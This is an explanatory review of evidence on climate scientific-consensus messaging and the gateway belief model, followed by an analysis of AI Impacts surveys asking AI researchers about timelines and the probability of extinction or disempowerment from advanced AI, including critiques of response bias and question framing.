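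The replication gave mixed support to the chain itself. Once the researchers held perceived consensus constant, the message had no clear further effect on any later answer. This means that the change in perceived consensus was large enough to account for the differences between the groups, as the model predicts for the first step. Landrum and Slater misread the result as showing that the groups did not differ.

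The evidence for the model's later steps was weaker. In the 2015 model, perceived consensus affected support only through the beliefs and worry. In the 2019 model, the total association between perceived consensus and support was 0.10 (in standard deviations), and 0.06 of it bypassed the beliefs and worry. The authors see this as strengthening the link between perceived consensus and support, but it also means that the beliefs and worry, which are supposed to explain the link, account for less than half of it.

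The 2019 paper concedes that the experiment can't establish that changes in belief and worry cause greater support for action. That would take separate experiments that change belief or worry directly. Researchers could, for instance, make some people more worried without mentioning scientists' agreement and see whether their support rose.

### Which changes first

Researchers can also study the order of events by questioning the same people months apart. If perceived consensus shapes belief, people who start with a high estimate of agreement should later hold stronger beliefs than others who started with the same beliefs but a lower estimate. If belief shapes perceived consensus, initial beliefs should predict later estimates of agreement among people who started with the same estimate. A cross-lagged panel analysis estimates both effects at once.

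In 2018, the psychologists John Kerr and Marc Wilson surveyed 356 psychology students in New Zealand twice, five months apart, and found that perceived consensus did not predict later belief. In the doctoral thesis *Why do we argue about science?*, Kerr (2021) concludes from longitudinal data that people's own beliefs may skew their perception of what scientists think.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2018) responded in *Perceptions of scientific consensus predict later beliefs* that the students were a poor test, because they already estimated agreement at 78 percent on average, and neither that figure nor their average belief changed over the five months. The stable averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because individual students could have moved in opposite directions. But a group that mostly agrees at the outset leaves less variation to analyze.

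They then ran the same kind of analysis on different data, a nationally representative panel of Americans. In March 2015, 1,263 people responded, and 905 of them answered again in September. Perceived consensus in March predicted belief in September (standardised coefficient 0.24), and belief in March also predicted perceived consensus in September (0.16). The difference between the two coefficients was not quite statistically significant.

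The American panel is better evidence than the student one because it is larger and far more varied. However, it supports influence in both directions and doesn't show that perceived consensus has the stronger effect. It also can't rule out a third explanation. The belief question had only four answers, ranging from global warming not happening to its being mostly human-caused, so two people who chose the same answer in March could have differed greatly in how convinced they were. If the more convinced one also gave a higher estimate of scientific agreement, that estimate would help to predict the September answer without having caused it.

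Kerr and Wilson's own experiment supports the model. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, also from 2018, they told some people that 97 percent of climate scientists agreed and others that 63 percent did. The messages changed people's beliefs, apparently by changing perceived consensus. Kerr acknowledges that this conflicts somewhat with the panel result. The two results are compatible if a message can change beliefs when people first receive it, but ordinary differences in perceived consensus mostly reflect what people already believed.

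### Who counts as an expert

Kahan's rival theory of how people respond to expert agreement, cultural cognition, holds that people judge who is an expert partly by whether that person's conclusions suit the values of their own group. In 2011 he published an experiment with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman in which they described a fictional scientist with impressive credentials to a sample of Americans. They told some participants that he had written that climate change was a serious risk, and others that he had written that it was too early to say so. People who favoured equality and community were more likely to call him a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when he warned of the risk, while people who favoured hierarchy and individualism were more likely to do so when he played it down.

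If people keep track of expert opinion in this way, each side will come to believe that most real experts agree with it. A message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change might then convince only people who already trust those scientists. Van der Linden and colleagues took the theory to predict that the message would even push the two sides further apart.

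The 2011 experiment is good evidence that values affect how people judge a single scientist. It's less clear that people treat a statistic about a whole profession the same way. Someone can believe that 97 percent of climate scientists agree and still think that climate scientists are wrong or biased. So the theory could be right even if conservatives readily accept the number, as long as accepting it does little to change their own beliefs. The two theories differ most over the second step of the chain.

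The message raised perceived consensus, the model's first step, more among Republicans than Democrats in the 2015 experiment, and more among conservatives than liberals in 2019. The 2019 increase was also larger among people who had doubted global warming. Much of the political difference may be because conservatives started further from the message's figure of 97 percent. Before the 2019 message, conservatives put the consensus at 62 percent on average and liberals at 76. If both groups had been equally receptive and closed half the distance to 97, conservatives would have gained 17.5 points and liberals 10.5. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap, but point out that it doesn't explain why conservatives were willing to update at all.

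On the second step, neither experiment found a larger effect among conservatives. When Kahan split the 2015 data by party, the message did not have a significantly greater effect on Republicans' beliefs, worry or support than on Democrats'. The 2019 experiment found no reliable difference by ideology in these effects, even with 6,301 people. The 2019 paper does report that conservatives' larger gains in perceived consensus had "indirect effects" on their beliefs and support, but these are calculated by multiplying coefficients in the path model, and the effect on support is 0.005 standard deviations.

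The same data are evidence against polarisation. The larger experiment found no opposite changes in the beliefs of conservatives and liberals, which it probably would have detected if the message had driven them apart. In a related experiment that van der Linden describes in his review, highly educated conservatives were especially unlikely to accept the scientific consensus at first, as Kahan's theory would predict, but they moved toward it along with everyone else after reading the message.

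Other early studies did find groups that resisted consensus messages. Landrum and Slater describe a 2016 experiment by Cook and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky in which a consensus message backfired among Americans who strongly supported unregulated markets. Those who read it attributed less of climate change to humans, and trusted scientists less, than similar people in the control group. A year later, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker ran a larger American experiment and found no such backfire. The message instead partly reduced the influence of free-market views on people's answers.

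## What later experiments found about consensus messages

Small effects are easy to miss or exaggerate in a single experiment, so researchers have pooled the results of many. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, averaging the effects and giving more weight to the precise ones. Reading a consensus message once raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations (*g*), but belief in the scientific fact by only 0.12. If answers follow a bell curve, about 71 percent of readers gave a higher estimate of agreement than the average person who saw no message, but only 55 percent held a stronger belief.

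Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, pooled 76 American experiments, with 76,033 participants, on all kinds of climate messages. Consensus messages, tested in 20 samples, improved climate attitudes by 0.09 on average. Other messages appealed to emotion, religion, national security or the economy. The average effect of all messages meant to strengthen climate attitudes was 0.08, and no type did significantly better than the rest.

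What the researchers asked about made more difference than the type of message.

| Attitude | Average effect of all messages (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | 0.11 |
| Belief that humans are causing it | 0.10 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.01 |

The last figure covers every type of message, so it doesn't estimate the effect of consensus messages on policy support. But it does show that policy support is hard to change. Rode and colleagues suggest that people may resist policies because of the cost, and that many messages targeted beliefs without mentioning a policy.

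### The same message in 27 countries

Most of these experiments took place in the United States, so they couldn't show whether consensus messages work elsewhere. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. They recruited 10,527 people in the summer of 2023, mostly through social media and mailing lists. They advertised a survey about popular news topics to avoid attracting people with strong opinions on climate change.

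Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and what percentage agree that it is a crisis. They then read one of three messages, chosen at random:

- The classic message was "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening".
- The updated message added that "88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis".
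- The control message was "97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice per day".

The control message contained the same number as the classic one, so merely reading a high percentage couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The 88 percent came from a survey of IPCC authors, although the message attributed it to climate scientists in general.

After reading a paragraph about the film *Dune 2*, participants estimated the agreement again and answered questions about their own views. The table compares the effects with those of the 2019 American replication. Each effect is the difference between groups divided by the spread of answers.

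| Answer | United States, 2019 | 27 countries, classic message | 27 countries, updated message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that it is happening | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief in human causes | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for action | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The effect on perceived consensus, 0.47 standard deviations, equals about 8 points on the original scale of 0 to 100. Before the message, people's estimates were 12.11 points too low on average, so the message closed roughly two-thirds of the gap. The margin of error on that average was about 0.32 points, which for 10,527 people implies a standard deviation of about 16.5 points (0.32 ÷ 1.96 × √10,527, before rounding), and 0.47 × 16.5 is about 8.

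The message raised perceived consensus by less than in the 2019 experiment, probably because participants already put the consensus at 85 percent on average. Of these participants, 68 percent had a university degree. Average estimates ranged from 76 percent in the Chinese sample to almost 90 percent in the German one, but these samples don't represent their countries. The general public gives lower estimates, so the message might well have a larger effect on them.

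Većkalov and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For belief in human causes, the results were 468 times more likely if the classic message had a small positive effect than if it had none. The ratio was 5 for worry and 0.62 for support for action, so the results for support were slightly more likely if the message had no effect.

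That is weak evidence, and it doesn't contradict the American replication. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on support runs from −0.03 to 0.08, which includes the 0.05 found in 2019. The experiment rules out a moderate effect on support but can't distinguish a very small one from zero.

The updated message had no clear advantage over the classic one in increasing belief that climate change is a crisis, worry or support. People had little misperception to correct, since they had already estimated that 84 percent of climate scientists considered climate change a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88 percent may be too low to persuade. An earlier experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen supports this idea. People who read that 80 percent of scientists agreed supported environmental policies less than people who read that 98 percent did.

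The design also helps show whether asking questions before the message inflates its effects. Participants in the American experiments answered every climate question beforehand. Većkalov and colleagues asked beforehand only about scientists' agreement, yet found similar effects on belief and worry, so repeating the other questions probably didn't create the American results. But the experiment can't show how well the message works without an initial guess, because everyone still estimated the percentage first.

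### Consensus messages against the alternatives

In a megastudy, researchers test many messages at once on the same outcomes, which allows a fairer comparison than pooling separate experiments. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions, including a consensus message, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured climate beliefs, policy support, willingness to share climate information, and effort on a task that led to tree planting.

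The consensus message was not the most effective intervention for any of these outcomes. Making climate change feel closer raised beliefs the most, by 2.3 percent, and writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 percent. Messages that provoked negative emotions increased willingness to share information by 12.1 percent. No intervention increased effort on the tree-planting task. As in the American meta-analysis, even the best interventions had little effect on beliefs and policy support.

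According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), the consensus message increased policy support by 9 percent in Romania and decreased it by 5 percent in Canada. These figures are too uncertain to guide national campaigns. If participants had been spread evenly over the 63 countries, the 11 interventions and a control group, each group in each country would have had about 80 people. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, chance alone could shift a country's result by about 8 points in either direction, and about three of the 63 countries would fall outside that range. The 27-country experiment found evidence against real variation between countries in the message's effect on support.

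Voelkel and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, searched 157 papers for the ten most-cited strategies and tested them on Americans. They asked people about their beliefs, concern, policy support and political intentions, and gave them a chance to donate money. The consensus message reduced donations, so a message that changes attitudes may not change behaviour in the same direction. But the study made fifty comparisons, across ten messages and five outcomes, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that consensus messages make people less generous.

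### A significant chain with a tiny effect at the end

A newer meta-analysis seems to contradict these weak results on policy support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and estimated the model's links together. It found that consensus messages had significant effects on both beliefs, on worry and on support for public action.

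Part of the apparent contradiction comes from two meanings of "direct". When Većkalov and colleagues report no direct effect on support, they mean that people who read the message and people in the control group gave similar answers. In a path model, a direct effect is only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through the model's other variables. An effect that passes entirely through perceived consensus would therefore be indirect, but it would still make the two groups' answers differ.

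The two methods also differ greatly in how small an effect they can detect. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived consensus is associated with 0.06 standard deviations more support. The indirect effect on support is then 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 35,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small between two groups. For the same chance, they would need only about 130 people to detect the rise in perceived consensus and about 2,200 to detect its association with support. The indirect effect can therefore be statistically significant in a study far too small to reliably detect the corresponding difference in support.

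The path model gets this extra precision by assuming that perceived consensus affects support. As in the first gateway experiments, the two are only known to be correlated. Even if the assumption is correct, "significant" means only that the effect is probably not zero.

The nine studies are also less independent than they may appear. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis included the 2019 American replication, whose 6,301 participants would make up almost half of the total of 12,975. The 27-country experiment can't have been included in full, because its participants and those of the replication together exceed that total. It also didn't measure beliefs before the message, as the model requires.

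Sander van der Linden, who led the work that introduced the gateway belief model, also wrote the 2025 meta-analysis with three coauthors, according to the publication list on the Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page. This overlap is a reason to want a replication by an independent team, but it is not evidence of bias. Van der Linden also coauthored the 27-country study, which found no clear effect on support.

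### What agreement suggests about the scientists

In the gateway belief model, a consensus message is information about the climate. But people may also take it as information about climate scientists. If nearly all the scientists agree, they may be skilled enough to have found the right answer, or they may share a bias.

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in a nationally representative survey of 2,545 Americans. They asked people to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. At each level, people rated their own belief from 0 to 100 and also rated the skill and bias of scientists on both sides.

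In the control group of 847 people, who received no other information, each extra point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on average. The ratio was similar in the 2019 replication, at about 0.2 points of belief for each point of perceived consensus. The message there raised perceived consensus by about 16 points and belief in human causes by 3.3 percent of the scale. The match is reassuring because people who answer the same question at five levels of agreement in a row might raise their answers just to be consistent.

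For each extra point of agreement, people also rated the scientists in the majority as 0.15 points more skilled, but 0.11 points more biased. In the statistical model, these and similar inferences about scientists accounted for 45 percent of the effect on belief in the first sample, 40 percent in a second, and 9 percent in a third, which was preregistered. Inferences about skill mattered most in each sample, but the overall share varies too much to support a firm figure.

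About a quarter of people became less convinced, on average, as the level of agreement rose. When agreement went from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent of people lowered their belief. Much of this result is probably noise, because a two-point increase in agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, and people's answers can easily vary by more than that. Some people may also find near-unanimity suspicious. Either way, replacing the familiar 97 percent with the higher figures from later paper counts is unlikely to make the message more persuasive.

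The other participants read one of two short texts along with the consensus levels. The text on the long history and foundations of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points beyond the effect of the consensus levels alone. The text on how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on belief. Neither text did much to reduce perceived bias.

Van Stekelenburg had tried a different kind of explanation in an earlier experiment, teaching people what "scientific consensus" means before telling them what scientists agree on. According to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*, this corrected mistaken beliefs about genetically modified food but worked less well for climate change. Adding a call for action may reduce trust in climate scientists. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions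 to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the published plan for a larger American experiment, cites a 2020 study in which trust fell after people read that individuals or governments needed to change what they do.

### Conservatives and climate sceptics

The pooled evidence doesn't show that consensus messages drive conservatives away from the scientific view. In the 2021 meta-analysis, their effect didn't differ significantly by political group. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) used data from 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to look for reactance, which is resistance to a message that people feel is pushing them. They concluded that conservatives may feel it, but found no evidence that the messages backfire overall.

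In the 27-country experiment, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of the consensus more than others did. As in the American experiments, they had started with lower estimates and so had more room to raise them. Among people who began at 75 percent, those on the left tended to raise their estimates more.

Vlasceanu and colleagues, however, found that their interventions largely affected only people who weren't climate sceptics. The two results are compatible because the people who learn most about what scientists think can still be the least willing to change their own beliefs or support a policy. This is close to what Kahan's theory of cultural cognition would predict, but without the polarisation that van der Linden and colleagues took the theory to imply.

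### Misinformation and lasting effects

If perceived consensus shapes other beliefs, misinformation that lowers perceived consensus should weaken those beliefs. Logemann and colleagues tested this by reanalysing two older American experiments. Both used the Oregon Petition, which claims that 31,487 American scientists reject human-caused climate change. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of the relevant experts signed.

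The larger experiment compared 392 people who saw the petition with 363 who solved a word puzzle. The averages below are adjusted for people's earlier answers.

| Answer | Puzzle | Petition | Difference divided by the spread of earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100) | 72.4 | 63.1 | −0.43 |
| Belief that it is happening (1–5) | 4.32 | 4.20 | −0.09 |
| Belief in human causes (1–5) | 3.14 | 3.02 | −0.10 |
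| Worry (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.38 | −0.08 |
| Support for action (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.24 | −0.13 |

All five differences are statistically significant. The petition weakened beliefs by about as much as consensus messages strengthen them, and it reduced support for action by more than the messages raised it in 2019 or in the 27 countries. The asymmetry was larger in the 2021 meta-analysis, where the average effect was −0.29 for messages meant to create doubt and 0.08 for messages meant to strengthen climate attitudes. The petition's effects may have been smaller because the participants leaned liberal.

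The petition's effects didn't closely follow the gateway belief model. People who lowered their estimate of the consensus also tended to lower their support for action, but neither their beliefs nor their worry reliably declined. Only about a third of the estimated effect on support passed through perceived consensus. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of misinformation does harm, but weaker evidence that it does so in the way the model describes.

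In the smaller experiment, all 207 people saw a pie chart of the 97 percent consensus, and about half saw the petition a week later. Those who saw the petition put the consensus at 82.7 percent, compared with 89.6 percent among those who didn't. This 7-point gap is smaller than the 9-point gap in the larger experiment, where nobody had seen the chart. The chart may have partly protected people from the petition's influence, but the participants in the two experiments were too different for a firm comparison.

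Većkalov and colleagues cite studies that found higher perceived consensus days and weeks after people read a message. One of these studies also found that repeating the message helped people who had come across contradictory information in between. The effects on belief and worry are difficult to detect even a few minutes after the message, so it is much harder to tell how long they last.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys in which people read a message on a screen. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) describes a test in which research assistants read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps, and reports that the message changed beliefs there too. If participants were split into two equal groups, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times the usual effect on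 belief. Either a conversation persuades people much better than a sentence on a screen, or chance made the effect look larger than it is.

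## Surveys asking AI researchers for the probability of catastrophe

The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask about machines that nobody has built yet, so researchers answer with dates and probabilities, whereas surveys of climate scientists ask about warming that has already happened.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early survey of this kind, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Some people feared that machines more intelligent than humans would arrive within decades, while others dismissed the idea as science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and 90% by 2075.

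AI Impacts has asked similar questions in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace has led four times. The 2023 survey appears to be the latest with published results. In October 2025 Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 survey.

The main results of the first three surveys, from the full paper that Grace and colleagues published in October 2025, are as follows.

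| Result | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than humans | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
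| Share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The survey ran in October 2023, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent.

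The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. The team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone the money or an equivalent donation to charity, and sent at least four reminders. The survey took an estimated 16 minutes.

No respondent saw all the questions. A computer assigned most questions to random subsets of respondents, which let the team cover more subjects and word the same question differently for different people. Because the assignment was random, each subset should resemble the full set of respondents, apart from chance differences.

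### The questions about extinction

Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned human extinction. For the first, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

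Near the end of the survey, each respondent was also asked to estimate one of three probabilities. The first was the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this, and the third was the probability that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

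| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the question about outcomes, 58 percent of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or higher. The mean estimate was 9 percent for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2 percent for human extinction or disempowerment from AI advances.

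Two of the medians contradict each other if taken literally. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the median was 10 percent for the narrower question and 5 percent for the broader one. Chance could explain the gap. The share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more was 51 percent for the narrower question and 47 percent for the broader one, and because people usually give round numbers, a few extra high answers can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

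It's also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. In the FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, Grace concedes that the answers don't separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment. She adds that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability, since some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Headlines about a 5 percent chance of extinction therefore probably overstate the median researcher's estimate for extinction alone.

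Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Of the 11 worrying scenarios the survey listed, the spread of false information was the one most often rated as deserving substantial or extreme concern, by 86 percent of respondents.

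The survey also summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median lower than 5 percent. It asked authors from two of the six conferences about the same five outcomes, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent.

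### Two dates for nearly the same event

One comparison in the survey tests how firmly researchers held their views about the future. In it, 1,714 researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

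To combine the answers, the team used each person's three pairs of years and probabilities to fit a curve that shows how the chance of the milestone rises over time. They then averaged the curves, and the average reached 50 percent in 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls 2047 a median estimate, but it isn't the median researcher's date.

This way of combining answers makes the 50 percent dates sensitive to how confident respondents were. The average curve for occupations rises from 10 percent in 2037 to 50 percent in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If respondents had been ten points more confident throughout, the 50 percent date would have been about twenty years earlier. The 10 percent dates for tasks (2027) and occupations (2037) are only a decade apart.

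Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations were first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that don't come to mind when people are asked about "every task". Respondents even predicted that surgeons and AI researchers would be automated later than the date when machines could do every task.

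The gap between answers to the two automation questions was larger than 60 years in all three surveys, so one unusual sample can't explain it. In another framing effect, asking for a year instead of a probability halved the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence. Neither result shows that researchers' views on extinction are equally unstable, and the four questions about extinction gave fairly similar medians. But those four questions were more alike than the two automation questions, so they were a weaker test of whether wording changes the answers.

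### Could the people who replied be unusual?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers soon after the results came out. Grace answered some of them there and most of the others in the AI Impacts FAQ.

One complaint is that the 15 percent response rate is low. Grace replies that it is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but based on that analysis, her team expected about 10 percent when more than 20,000 people are invited. A University College London survey of AI researchers got 4 percent. These comparisons show that the team recruited competently, but they don't rule out non-response bias.

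Among respondents, 58 percent gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5 percent. If only half of all the invited researchers would have done so, that half must have been about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest. Any larger difference in response rates would mean that the true median was below 5 percent.

Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied to the survey at 69 percent of the average rate, and people who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. These differences probably didn't matter much, because the groups held similar opinions. Academics and people in industry both gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, but their median was 10 percent, so more replies from them would have raised the overall figures.

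If researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent had also been 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 31 percent instead of 38. The finding that a large minority of AI researchers saw a substantial risk is therefore less sensitive to uneven response rates than the median of 5 percent.

People who already feared AI may have been keener to take part. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers probably were, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", and so are unlikely to have joined the survey because of a long-standing fear of AI, also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

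That comparison can't detect people who stayed away because they thought the subject was nonsense. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to answer. In 2024 Grace's team asked people who didn't take the survey why they hadn't. Twelve replied, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as 10 percent of non-respondents had such reasons, and says the effect would be small even if they did.

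The arithmetic partly supports her. If 10 percent of non-respondents had declined for such reasons, and all of them would have answered below 5 percent, the share giving at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58 to 53 percent, but the median would not change. The median would drop below 5 percent if the proportion who declined for such reasons were about 16 percent, and two out of twelve is 17 percent. Twelve replies are far too few to tell which proportion is closer to the truth.

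Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation to take the survey because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She suspected that it would attract junior people with less email to answer. But among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, about the same share as among everyone else. The share was lower, at 48 percent, among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field, so their median estimate was just under 5 percent.

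Mitchell also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who had published at the four venues Grace's team added in 2023 gave similar answers to those from the original two, but all six venues publish mainly technical work. The survey therefore can't show how ethics specialists would have answered.

Selection also happens before researchers are invited to a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, because they are the ones who chose to work on it. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this problem, which resembles the worry about who becomes a climate scientist.

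### Skipped questions and funding

Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that only about a quarter of respondents were shown the question about extinction within 100 years. Some critics had seen that only 655 people answered it and concluded that most respondents had skipped it. The three versions of the question together received 2,637 answers, equal to 95 percent of all participants. Grace calculates that the median would still have been 5 percent even if the least worried 5 percent of people had quit early and another 5 percent had skipped the question.

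This answers the objection for 2023 but not for 2022, when 27 percent of the 738 respondents didn't finish the survey. The share of respondents who put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more was 48 percent in 2022 and 38 percent in 2023. Some of this apparent fall could be because unworried people quit the 2022 survey before they reached the question.

The survey's funding also attracted suspicion. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey, and Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from several backers of effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI felt the attention to existential risk came at the expense of other problems.

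Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money was paid to respondents to reduce the bias that critics suspect. She also told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

Funders can't change the answers 2,778 researchers gave, and the team has published the questions and anonymised data for anyone to reanalyse. But funding can influence which topics a survey covers. This concern is close to Dietterich's main objection, and paying respondents doesn't address it.

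### Whether the questions presuppose the threat

Dietterich said many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to telling people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from questions like that could support an alarming conclusion.

Grace's FAQ doesn't answer this directly. Its closest response is that half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction. Grace defended asking about extinction at all, telling Scientific American that people need to know whether most AI researchers consider it a concern and that at least one survey should find out.

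The results allow a partial test of the objection, because only the question about five outcomes included the assumption that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Respondents gave answers at least as high to the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which did not include it, so the assumption doesn't explain why so many researchers reported a substantial risk.

The broader complaint, that asking about extinction makes it seem more likely, has more support. When respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes, the one that gave extinction as an example got a mean of 9 percent. When a question asked only about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2 percent. Largely the same people answered both questions, so a difference in who replied can't explain the gap. The difference in wording might explain it, because someone could have counted disempowerment as merely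 "bad" in the first question. But the first question also made people think about good outcomes, which may have kept their answers down.

Another answer suggests that respondents hadn't simply adopted the surveyors' outlook. Of the 671 researchers who were asked, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can believe that the public is worried for the wrong reasons and still see some risk themselves.

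### What an answer of 5 percent means

People who answered 5 percent may only have meant that the chance was small. Grace's FAQ cites a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

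Grace gives several reasons to doubt that respondents to her survey answered 5 percent when they meant a tiny probability. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave answers well above 10 percent, which are also unlikely to stand for tiny probabilities. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and were presumably more used to considering unlikely events, gave higher answers than the rest, with a median of 9 percent.

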